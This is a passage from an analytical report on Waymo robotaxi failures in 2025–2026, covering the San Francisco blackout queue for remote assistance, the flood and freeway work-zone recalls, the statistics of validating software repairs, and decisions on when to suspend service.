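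| 1,200 | 24 | 533 | 40 minutes |
| 1,600 | 32 | 933 | 70 minutes |

Doubling the fleet from 800 to 1,600 multiplies the number of waiting cars by seven, so a safety check from the early days of a service becomes dangerous if the operator leaves it unchanged as the fleet grows. After the blackout, Waymo said it was refining the check "to match our current scale".

Even the corrected model doesn't account for blocked traffic. A car waiting for help at the front of a lane blocks everything behind it, including other robotaxis that don't need human help. A Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. At the January conference, a rideshare driver described sitting in heavy rain behind a Waymo that had stalled in the middle of the road.

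Blocked streets slow traffic, so each car reaches fewer signals and requests help less often. But jammed junctions also prompt requests about blocked lanes and drivers behaving oddly, which probably take longer to answer than requests about a dead traffic light. The number of stopped vehicles can keep rising after the queue of requests has levelled off.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in mid-February, when the company had 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. KQED reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, but 70 is the number on duty at once, so the full staff must be several times larger. Waymo has not published a figure for the night of the blackout, and it may have added agents between December and February.

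The agents work at four sites, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. About half are in the United States. They include a senior team that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. According to Waymo's letter, agents need a separate certification for each type of request, and a car is matched only with an agent who holds the right one. At most seventy agents could therefore have answered a question about a dark signal, and the true number was probably lower because the same agents were serving every other city.

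Waymo told Markey that its ratio of agents to cars was confidential, though the two numbers it published give the average. That company-wide average is not much use for judging the response to a blackout, which depends on how many qualified people are free to help one city in a given hour.

At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on staff in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Jain replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout, and he is probably right. Waymo puts the typical one-way signal delay at 150 milliseconds for its American sites and 250 for those abroad, and an extra tenth of a second hardly matters to a car that has been waiting for minutes. Distant staff can also keep working when San Francisco loses power.

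Staffing is a more serious matter, and Waymo said very little about it. Jain told the supervisors that the company analyses demand in detail and can increase remote assistance to match. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added. According to SFCTA, the company also declined to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Nobody outside Waymo can therefore check whether its staff could handle the same surge today.

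Extra staff help most if they arrive early. In the worked example, the simple formula gives 80 cars waiting after half an hour. If ten more agents log in at that point, the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and clear the backlog in another 20 minutes. If the ten arrive after two hours, the backlog is 320 cars and takes 80 minutes to clear.

An operator can also run fewer cars. Zoox, another American robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Fortune, called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo had let too many cars need help at once. By that reasoning, Waymo should have noticed that it had more cars on the road than its staff could support.

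### Were 70 people really too few?

Waymo's own figures don't quite account for a backlog. If the 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., there would have been about 11 a minute, far fewer than the 160 in the worked example. Even if every crossing had needed a 90-second answer, 16 people could have kept up.

The crossings were presumably bunched together. If half of them came in the hour after five o'clock and every one required a human response, Waymo would have needed 88 people for San Francisco alone, which is more than it had. But the company says its cars request help only occasionally. If they did so at one signal in ten, nine people would have been enough. Waymo also told Markey that a response normally takes seconds, and at that speed it would have needed even fewer people.

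Something else must have added to the load. Perhaps the cars requested help at most of the dark signals rather than a few, or each answer took several minutes because the junctions were jammed. Perhaps only a few agents had the right certification. A large share of the requests may also have been about traffic rather than the signals. Waymo could settle this by publishing hourly request counts and response times.

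### The mobile network

Trouble with the mobile network is another possible explanation. Experts in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had knocked out cellular service and cut the cars off from remote help. Bryant Walker Smith raised the same possibility, as speculation, in an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Waymo does not mention the network in its public account or in its filing, although the commission had asked for the causes of the stoppages. Dnistran (2025) asked the company whether slow mobile data had played a part and promised to add the answer to *Here’s Why Waymo’s Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage*, but none has appeared there.

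A complete loss of the link is unlikely to have been the main cause. Waymo's cars are supposed to find a safe place to pull over when they can't hold a stable connection, according to its letter to Markey, which is a better design than the one that apparently left Baidu's cars standing on the ring roads in Wuhan. Cars that had lost contact should therefore have tried to leave the junction, though a traffic jam might have stopped them. Waymo was also able to order its fleet to pull over and park that evening, so it must still have been in contact with much of the fleet.

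A slow network is more plausible. An agent has to see the junction before confirming that it is safe, and if the pictures load slowly over the mobile network, each answer takes longer and the same staff handle fewer requests. In the worked example, if each answer took 120 seconds instead of 90, the staff's capacity would fall from 13.3 answers a minute to 10. By the simple formula, the backlog after an hour would then be 360 cars instead of 160. Waymo's account of its backlog would be true but incomplete, because it left out one of the causes.

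Cell sites often have backup batteries that last a few hours, so a power cut in the early afternoon could have weakened the network by the evening. This explanation fits the timing only loosely, and nightfall and Saturday evening traffic would fit it just as well.

Smith also suggested that the agents might have been able to contact the cars, but that the cars rejected their proposals. Waymo confirms that its software can reject a proposal as unsafe. There may have been no acceptable way through a junction full of stationary traffic, in which case more staff would not have helped.

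### Telling the cars about the blackout

Within six weeks, Waymo set up an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that its staff can act sooner. It also built a way to mark an area as blacked out and send that information to the cars. Jain said at the hearing that a car with information about a regional outage doesn't need to contact remote assistance at each dark signal, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

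In the queue model, this lowers *a*. If the cars in the worked example requested help at one signal in 20 instead of one in ten, they would send 8 requests a minute, and 12 people could answer them. The marking also means staff don't have to confirm the same dead junction for every car.

The change makes sense because a human check is much less useful in a blackout. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dead, and that a car mistakes one working signal in 100,000 for a dead one. Out of a million signals, the car will see about 110 as dark, and 10 of those will be working. That error rate, one in 11, is high enough to justify asking a human to check. In a blackout where half the signals have failed, the car will see about 500,000 as dark and be wrong about five of them. That is one in 100,000, so a human check adds almost nothing.

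The risk is that an area is marked as blacked out when it has power. Power usually returns a few blocks at a time. If an area stays marked after its power is back, a signal that appears dark again has a one in 11 chance of working, and the car no longer checks with a person. The same applies to streets just outside the blackout that are marked by mistake. Forecasts from the utility, PG&E, are not a safe guide either, since its estimates of when it would restore power on 20 December were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

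A wrong marking would also affect every car in the area at once, whereas an agent's mistake affects one. Waymo has replaced a shared queue with shared information, and either can fail for the whole fleet. A bad marking would not directly cause a crash, because the cars' own sensors should still make them brake for anything crossing their path. But it would remove a safeguard when drivers are tired, junctions are dark and police officers may be directing traffic by hand.

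Waymo has not explained where it gets the boundaries of a blackout, how often it updates them, or which situations still cause a car to request human help. A careful system would still request a human check whenever a car detects a lit signal nearby or cross traffic that isn't stopping.

### No second blackout

The new software does not seem to have been tested by another blackout of this size, though two later events in San Francisco were similar enough to be mistaken for such a test.

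On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park at the northern end of the city, as crowds tried to leave a fireworks display. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that many people in the area had lost mobile service. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Koopman told the station that a car with no connection can't get help, and that a company with a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once.

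As far as anyone reported, the traffic lights were working that night, so the marking system had no role. The episode shows that the repair reduces only one type of request. A fleet can still run out of human help when a crowd, a closed road or a weak mobile signal strands many cars at once.

The second event was a run of storms in November. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that after Waymo cars caused some traffic jams in flooded streets, the company paused its entire San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms arrived. Storms often bring down power lines, but with the passenger service paused, Waymo would have learned little from any dark traffic signals about how its new software copes with a full fleet on the road.

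## One software fault in every car: flooded streets and freeway work zones in 2026

In Wuhan and San Francisco, robotaxis stopped and blocked the road. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and kept driving into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. The fleet kept working, and each car drove normally until it met one of these hazards, where it was likely to make the same mistake as the cars before it.

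Because the cars run the same software, the operator can learn something about all of them from one car's mistake. Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that their software has a flaw that would send every car into a particular closed lane. Without the flaw, they expect a car to stray in by chance once in 10,000 passes. After one car enters the lane, the probability of the flaw rises from 5% to 99.8% under Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence), so the next car to reach that lane will almost certainly enter it too.

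Real cars running the same software don't always behave alike, since a lorry alongside or rain on a camera can change what the software does. But Waymo's cars came fairly close to behaving alike. Five drove into closed freeway sections in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May.

### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. It detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed and drove on. Waymo gave this account when it notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of the defect, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026). The report does not name the city. *Waymo Halts Robotaxis in 5 Cities as Flood Patch Fails in Atlanta* (Park, 2026), a secondary account based on TechCrunch and local news, places the car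 near Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, and says that the water swept it downstream and recovery took several days.

Park also quotes Glen Chou of Georgia Tech, who told a local news outlet that water is hard for the sensors because lidar pulses reflect off it unpredictably and cameras judge depth poorly in heavy rain. Those limits may explain other failures, but in this case the car had detected the water. Waymo described the defect as a faulty response, in which a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane.

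Most standing water is shallow, so slowing down is usually a sensible response. A car that stopped for every large puddle on a 40-mile-an-hour road would risk the kind of rear-end crash that happened in Wuhan. The software needed to distinguish puddles from creeks, or to turn away when it could not.

Waymo did not have a repair for this, so it restricted the conditions in which its cars would drive. On the day of the incident, it changed the cars' maps and added weather controls to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April. According to Park, Waymo paused its San Antonio service the same day. The recall report, dated 6 May, covers all 3,791 Waymo cars able to drive without a human. All of them already had the new limits, but Waymo was still developing the final repair.

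### The storm in Atlanta

The limits could help only if Waymo knew in time where flooding was likely. According to Park, Waymo told TechCrunch that its triggers included alerts from the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster.

On the night of 20 May a storm flooded part of Midtown Atlanta. Park reports that water was already standing in the streets before the weather service had issued a flash flood warning, or even a milder watch or advisory. A driverless Waymo car drove into a flooded street and was stuck for about an hour before a crew pulled it out.

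Before a restriction based on alerts can take effect, forecasters have to judge from radar and rain gauges that flooding is likely and publish an alert. The operator's system then has to turn the alert into a list of roads to avoid, and the cars have to change their routes. A street with a blocked drain can flood before forecasters publish an alert, and some streets flood in storms too small to justify one. Waymo could have used a more sensitive trigger, such as a forecast of moderate rain, but it would then have cancelled rides on many evenings when no street flooded.

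The interim measure also made every Waymo car in Atlanta depend on the same alert. When the alert didn't come, none of them had that protection, whatever their own sensors detected.

On 21 May, according to Park, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Dallas, Houston and Austin. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it had widened the pause "out of an abundance of caution". The other four cities had the same software and relied on the same kind of alert, so the failure in Atlanta was good evidence that cars there were also at risk in the next storm. Suspending the whole service also made more sense than avoiding a few roads, because Waymo had just found that it could not predict which streets would flood. A street in Midtown may well have a lower speed limit than the faster roads described in the recall. If so, the defect was wider than Waymo had thought.

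The pause lasted less than a month. On 19 June, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) quoted Waymo as saying it was operating "as normal on surface streets in all cities". But it still had to stop for bad weather, and in November it paused its San Francisco service ahead of a storm.

### Two ways into a closed freeway

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The work-zone entries that led to the first recall began the following April in Phoenix, with one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that the cars had not recognised signs closing the ramps and had driven past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the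 way its cars received and responded to information about closures. The restriction applied only in Phoenix, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

On 18 May seven cars already on the freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area entered work zones by driving between the cones that closed off the next lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both.

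An example with invented numbers illustrates the second reason. Planning software typically gives each possible path a penalty for every risk along it and chooses the path with the lowest total. If driving between cones carries a penalty of 50 and staying in lane behind a hard-braking vehicle carries a penalty of 80, the car will drive between the cones, even though it has detected them correctly. Better sensors would not prevent this, just as they would not have helped the car in San Antonio. Engineers would have to raise the penalty for entering a work zone, then check that the cars did not start braking too hard or swerving the other way.

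Waymo's April measures dealt with closed ramps, so they did little to keep cars from driving through gaps between cones. An operator can fix the fault it has seen and still leave a closely related one in every car.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a San Francisco couple whose car sped through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit. One rider feared dying, and Waymo offered three free rides, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The cars hit nothing and injured no one when they drove into work zones in April and May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

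### The first freeway pause and the June repair

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area entries, this time in all its freeway markets. Park dates the pause to 21 May, which may be when the public heard about it. The Safety Board decided on 8 June to conduct a recall, and Waymo filed the report on 17 June.

The June recall covered 3,871 cars, and the flood recall covered 3,791. The two groups overlapped heavily, but the June recall applied only to cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, which could use freeways without a driver. The report describes 13 entries, six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area, and mentions unspecified "other events", so 13 is a minimum.

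Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and every car that could drive without a human had it by 29 June. In an amended report on 2 July, which NHTSA also published, the company said the software was better at recognising work zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. A car that detected it might be in a work zone would also slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles. Waymo had also improved its information about planned closures, and remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered one.

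Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, but Sataua reports that freeway rides came back gradually from late July. Both dates could be right if the cars first drove on freeways without paying passengers. The pause would then have lasted about five weeks for the first cars and more than two months for passengers.

According to Waymo's dates, the first cars returned to the freeway nine days after the installation began. The company had stopped driverless freeway trips for most of the time it was developing the repair, so its evidence that the repair worked must have come mainly from simulation, test tracks and drives with staff behind the wheel.

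### The relapse in autumn

According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo later reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Judging by the dates, they include the three cars that drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November.

The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get round California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back all traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the robotaxi drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. A video of the attempt spread widely on social media, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

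A traffic break differs from a work zone because there may be no cones or signs, and a car has to treat a few moving police vehicles as a barrier across the whole road, including the shoulder. Waymo's June software improved how a car responded to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a work zone. As described, that change would not have helped on an open stretch of freeway.

Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the federal recall report, which Wilkins quotes. The phrase suggests that the update was meant to keep cars away from closures rather than improve how they behaved at one. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction. This incident and the one involving three cars on US 101 were four days apart, though the two are easy to confuse in news reports.

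According to ABC News, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide on 11 November, the day of the California DMV's freeway ban. The pause did not become widely known until about 17 November. Waymo continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the June repair had failed or the cars had met something new. Wilkins quotes a description of the autumn defect, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, that is close to one of the two reasons Waymo gave in June. (Wilkins credits the words to the DMV but links them to the federal recall report.) The repair may have worked for most cone layouts and failed for a few, or a later software release could have undone part of it. The DMV took the simpler view that Waymo had made changes after May and its cars had kept entering work zones anyway.

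### Five recalls in a year

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the junction recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its software for this recall on 6 November, the day of the Highway Patrol incident, but that incident happened on a freeway, not at a junction.

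Rivers believes each of the November recalls covers the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The freeway recall includes Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth.

| Filed | Defect | Cars | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Moving off before a school bus has turned off its red lights or folded in its stop arm | Nearly 3,000, going by a later federal inquiry | New software, now in doubt |
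| 6 May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final repair in development when Waymo filed |
| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway work zones | 3,871 | New software in all cars by 29 June |
| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet; cars stay off freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | Responding wrongly to hand signals at junctions | 4,488 | New software by 6 November |

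The repair in the school-bus recall, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), may not have worked either. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. Park counts at least 24 violations in one Austin school district in the 2025–2026 school year.

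### How many clean passages are enough?

If Waymo installs a new repair and its cars then pass 300 work zones without driving into any of them, the failure rate might be zero, or it might just be too low to show up in 300 passes.

If each passage has the same chance *p* of failure and the passages are independent, the chance of *n* clean passages in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. When *n* is large, that value is almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean passages, the limit is 3/300, or 1%.

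If the cars fail once in *n* passages, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they would need roughly 470 passages, including the failure, to support the same 1% limit.

Waymo reported 13 entries in spring and 11 in autumn, and none caused a collision. By the same rule, the upper limit on the risk of a collision is about 12% per entry, or one collision for every eight entries. The true risk may be much lower, but 24 entries are too few to show that.

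A 1% limit is also far too high for a fleet that meets work zones all day. Waymo has not published how many of its half a million weekly rides pass a freeway work zone, but if one in 50 did, that would be 10,000 rides a week. At a failure rate of 1%, about 100 cars a week would drive into closed lanes. The eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November work out to about 1.5 a week, or one in every 6,600 of these rides on the same assumption.

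Waymo would need about 20,000 passages without a failure to rule out a rate that high. Software no better than October's would have nearly a two-in-three chance of completing a 3,000-passage test without a failure.

Test drives with staff at the wheel can gather this evidence at much less risk, because the driver can brake before the car reaches the cones. They are slow, though. If 50 test cars each pass six work zones a night, they make 300 passages a day:

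| Failure rate to rule out | Clean passages needed | Time with 50 test cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.7 years |

### Ten zones or 300?

The table is too optimistic because it treats every passage as a separate trial. The 13 entries in spring happened on only three dates, and at least six of the 11 in autumn came in two groups of three. Cars with the same software tend to fail or succeed together at the same place. If 300 cars pass the same well-marked work zone safely, the last 299 add very little to what the first one showed.

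In the extreme case, where every car does the same thing at a given site, 300 passages spread over ten work zones are worth only ten trials. The upper limit is then 26%, not 1%. (With so few trials the exact formula is better than the rule of three, which gives 30%.)

For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of passages by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of passages at each site and *ρ* measures how similar the results at one site are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 passages at each of ten sites and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 300 passages count as about 19 independent ones, and the limit is about 14%. Waymo would learn more from visiting 300 different closures once each, with different cones, signs, lighting and traffic. But a city has a limited number of freeway closures on a given night, and California accounted for most of Waymo's business and several of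 the known failures.

Engineers can also replay recordings of the 24 entries in simulation to check whether new software would have avoided them. Replay is less useful for finding new kinds of entry, as Waymo discovered when its cars missed ramp signs in April and then drove between cones in May.

### A clean summer

The rule of three works for days as well as passages if the amount of driving stays steady. If a fleet has no failures in *T* days, the upper limit on its failure rate is three per *T* days.

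Waymo's recall report, as Rivers and Wilkins describe it, counts incidents only from 1 October. If there were none in the roughly 65 days between the return in late July and the end of September, that is long enough to rule out a rate higher than about one entry every three weeks. Waymo then had eight entries in 37 days, or about one every five days. At that rate, the earlier 65 days should have brought about 14, so luck is a poor explanation for having none, even allowing for cars that fail in groups.

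More likely, conditions changed. Waymo was bringing freeway rides back gradually, so its cars probably passed far fewer work zones in August than in October. There may also have been more roadworks in autumn, or the software may have changed. Cars may also have entered closed lanes in the summer in incidents that are missing from the report. Waymo could clear this up by publishing how many work zones its cars passed and how many they entered each month.

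Waymo had recorded more than 270 million driverless miles by June, but Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Strictly, the count of clean passages restarts with every release, so an operator that releases new software every few weeks would never reach 30,000 on one version with the test fleet in the table. In practice, most of the software stays the same between releases, so engineers carry over some of the evidence, but they have to judge how much.

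Floods are harder still because even a large fleet may meet only a handful of impassable roads in a year, so Waymo can't wait for 300 of them. It can flood a test track or simulate deep water, and keep its cars away from streets that may flood until it trusts the results. Keeping cars away depends on timely alerts. An operator can check these without putting a car on the road, by comparing when streets flooded in the past with when the weather service issued its warnings.

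## Deciding when to suspend: signals, authority and timing

When robotaxis begin to fail, someone has to decide whether the rest of the fleet should keep running. They usually have to decide within hours and with incomplete information. The operator must also choose how large an area to close and what would justify reopening it.

### What the operator can see

Every car reports its position, its speed and any request for help, so an operator can count its stopped cars and see how long each request has waited. The waiting time is usually more informative, because a stopped car may only be stuck in traffic, but lengthening waits mean the staff are falling behind on requests.

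Other signals come from outside the company, such as weather warnings, a utility's estimate of when power will return, and calls from the police or fire service. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, the calls began early but Waymo was slow to answer them. SFMTA reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March 2026 hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

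Waymo had some warning of this weakness. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. A California law, AB 1777, gave operators until July 2026 to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds, according to KQED. A faster answer helps with the decision to suspend the fleet only if the person who picks up can alert someone with the power to make it.

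### Who can give the order

Waymo has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, according to its January filing. The filing mentions "clear escalation pathways" but does not identify who has the authority to suspend service in a city. In April 2026, Waymo's Safety Board took four days to decide on the flood recall, which would be far too slow in a blackout.

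State regulators can restrict or suspend a permit, but they also need time. The California DMV imposed its freeway ban two days after the last of the November work-zone incidents. A mayor can act at once but has little formal power over robotaxis, as KQED noted after the Presidio gridlock of July 2026. AB 1777 lets first responders order cars away from an emergency scene, but the rest of the fleet keeps running. In the first few hours of a mass incident, then, usually only the operator can suspend the service, and everyone else has to ask it to do so.

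### The blackout, hour by hour

Waymo's filing gives four clock times for Saturday 20 December. Others come from the city's records and from texts between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained. Mass Transit reprinted the *Chronicle*'s story as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Most of the rest come from two local reports, one by Mission Local (2025) and the other, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, by Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025).

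| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | A Waymo car blocks the first fire crew at the burning substation | SFMTA |
| About 2:30 p.m. | The main blackout begins, and a caller reports a stalled Waymo at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard | Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell |
| About 3 p.m. | Dispatchers start calling the hotline; Waymo recalls some cars because its own facilities have lost power | SFMTA; Waymo |
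| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the *Chronicle* it is still serving the city and monitoring the situation | Mass Transit |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote assistance surge | Waymo |
| 5:28 p.m. | The city asks Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers report a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue and wait on hold | SFMTA |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana about a blocked fire engine on Grant Avenue | Mass Transit |
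| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service | Waymo |
| Shortly after 7 p.m. | Waymo announces the suspension | Mission Local |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that the reported locations are clear and all trips have ended | Mass Transit |

The time of Sunday's restart is less certain. Mission Local reports that Waymo announced that afternoon that its cars were back on the roads, while Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell put the announcement at 7 p.m. The suspension therefore lasted between 18 and 25 hours.

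On 22 December Lurie said he had phoned Mawakana to ask for the cars' immediate removal, and that Waymo had done as he asked, according to Mass Transit. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell thought Waymo might have removed its cars because of that request rather than on its own initiative. The known times don't show whether it did. Lurie's first text came nine minutes before the suspension, but it reported one blocked fire engine. The phone call was before 8:24 p.m., but nobody has published the exact time. In the exchange that began at 8:24, Lurie still asked whether the cars were completely off the roads. If he called after 5:55, he may have hurried the removal but cannot have prompted the suspension.

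Waymo has given several reasons of its own. It cited the slow answers and congestion in its filing, and added in its public account that officials were urging people to stay off the streets. At the March hearing, the company said it had found PG&E's estimates for restoring power too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. These reasons are compatible, and the last suggests that Waymo spent part of the afternoon expecting the problem to end by itself.

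### The missing times

The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how long the stoppages lasted before the company took corrective action, but Waymo's 30 January reply, which includes a timeline, gives no durations.

The company also hasn't published when its managers first considered a suspension, when the last car left the road, or when service restarted. Mawakana wrote in her text that staff had "cleared before 7", but she seems to mean the places Lurie had reported. Some cars were still returning to base at 8:24. Without the unpublished times, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo was slow to notice the trouble, to decide, or to carry out its decision, and each delay would need a different remedy.

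### Koopman's case for stopping earlier

Phil Koopman blamed the jams on an "operational management failure" rather than on the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

The city's records largely support him. By about 3 p.m., Waymo's own facilities had lost power, a car had obstructed the fire crew at the substation, and dispatchers were calling the hotline. A suspension then would have given Waymo nearly two hours of daylight to clear the streets before requests surged. It would probably also have prevented the other two emergency delays in the fire department's records. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because of a stalled Waymo, and the Grant Avenue fire crew set out at 5:32.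 Suspending at 5 p.m. might have been too late to prevent either delay, since cars remained on the streets for some time after the actual order at 5:55.

The decision was harder at 3 p.m. than it appears now. Waymo says its cars were still crossing dark signals without notable problems, and PG&E's estimates implied the power would soon be back. Riders also had fewer alternatives. One resident told Fortune he needed a car to the airport because the outage had closed his train station. But a large power cut was foreseeable. The head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre told Axios that California "loses power all the time". Waymo could therefore have decided in advance how bad an outage had to be before it suspended service.

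The dispatchers spent the afternoon of the outage on hold, although Waymo told Fortune that it had "closely coordinated" with city officials throughout. They had no direct line to Waymo's executives, whom Lurie reached almost immediately, according to the city's emergency management director. That evening Mawakana apologised to Lurie for a "disconnect" over the news that the streets were clear. In March Waymo's Sam Cooper called the company's delay in setting up clear communication with the city "unacceptable".

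William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and told the *Chronicle* that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them cross without the human check. Waymo has since reduced those checks, which should make a suspension less necessary in the next blackout, but not in a flood or a loss of the data link.

### Reactive, staged and advance pauses

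The December suspension was reactive, meaning it followed visible failures. A reactive pause is based on good evidence and is rarely unnecessary, but by the time that evidence is available, some cars are already blocking streets.

Five days later, on 25 December, Waymo acted sooner and paused its Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning early that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. An official warning gives the operator a clear trigger, but a street can flood before the warning arrives, as Waymo found in Atlanta the following May.

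In a staged pause, the operator shrinks the fleet before stopping it. On 18 November 2026, a line of storms crossed the Bay Area during the morning commute. Waymo said it had tracked the weather for hours and scaled back operations before stopping, according to *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) in Focal News, a small local outlet. Shortly after 11 a.m., Waymo told riders through its app that the service had paused. The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, and was still in force at 3 p.m.

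Scaling back the fleet did not keep every car out of the floodwater. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that one car blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes several cars causing traffic jams. More cars might have got stuck if the full fleet had been running, but Waymo has not said how many it withdrew or when.

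Even a modest cut in the number of cars on the road can help if the main danger is a queue for human help. In the worked example of the blackout, 800 cars overwhelmed twenty remote staff, while 600 left no lasting queue. An operator that withdrew a quarter of its cars in time would have avoided the backlog and kept three quarters of its service. In a flood, though, any car that reaches deep water can get stuck however few others are driving, so withdrawing a quarter of the fleet prevents only about a quarter of the strandings.

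Five days after that storm, Waymo paused service in advance, based on a forecast. On Sunday 22 November it announced that its Bay Area service would stop at 4 a.m. on Monday. The company cited "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An atmospheric river is a long band of very moist air that can bring days of heavy rain, and king tides are the highest tides of the year. At 4 a.m. few people are travelling, so cars can return to their depots along quiet, passable streets.

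Operators lose more rides when they pause in advance. Waymo was closed on Monday, when forecasters expected some tidal flooding, but the tides would peak on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the next storm was due on Tuesday. Lurie advised residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel. Barmann reported that the pause had no end date.

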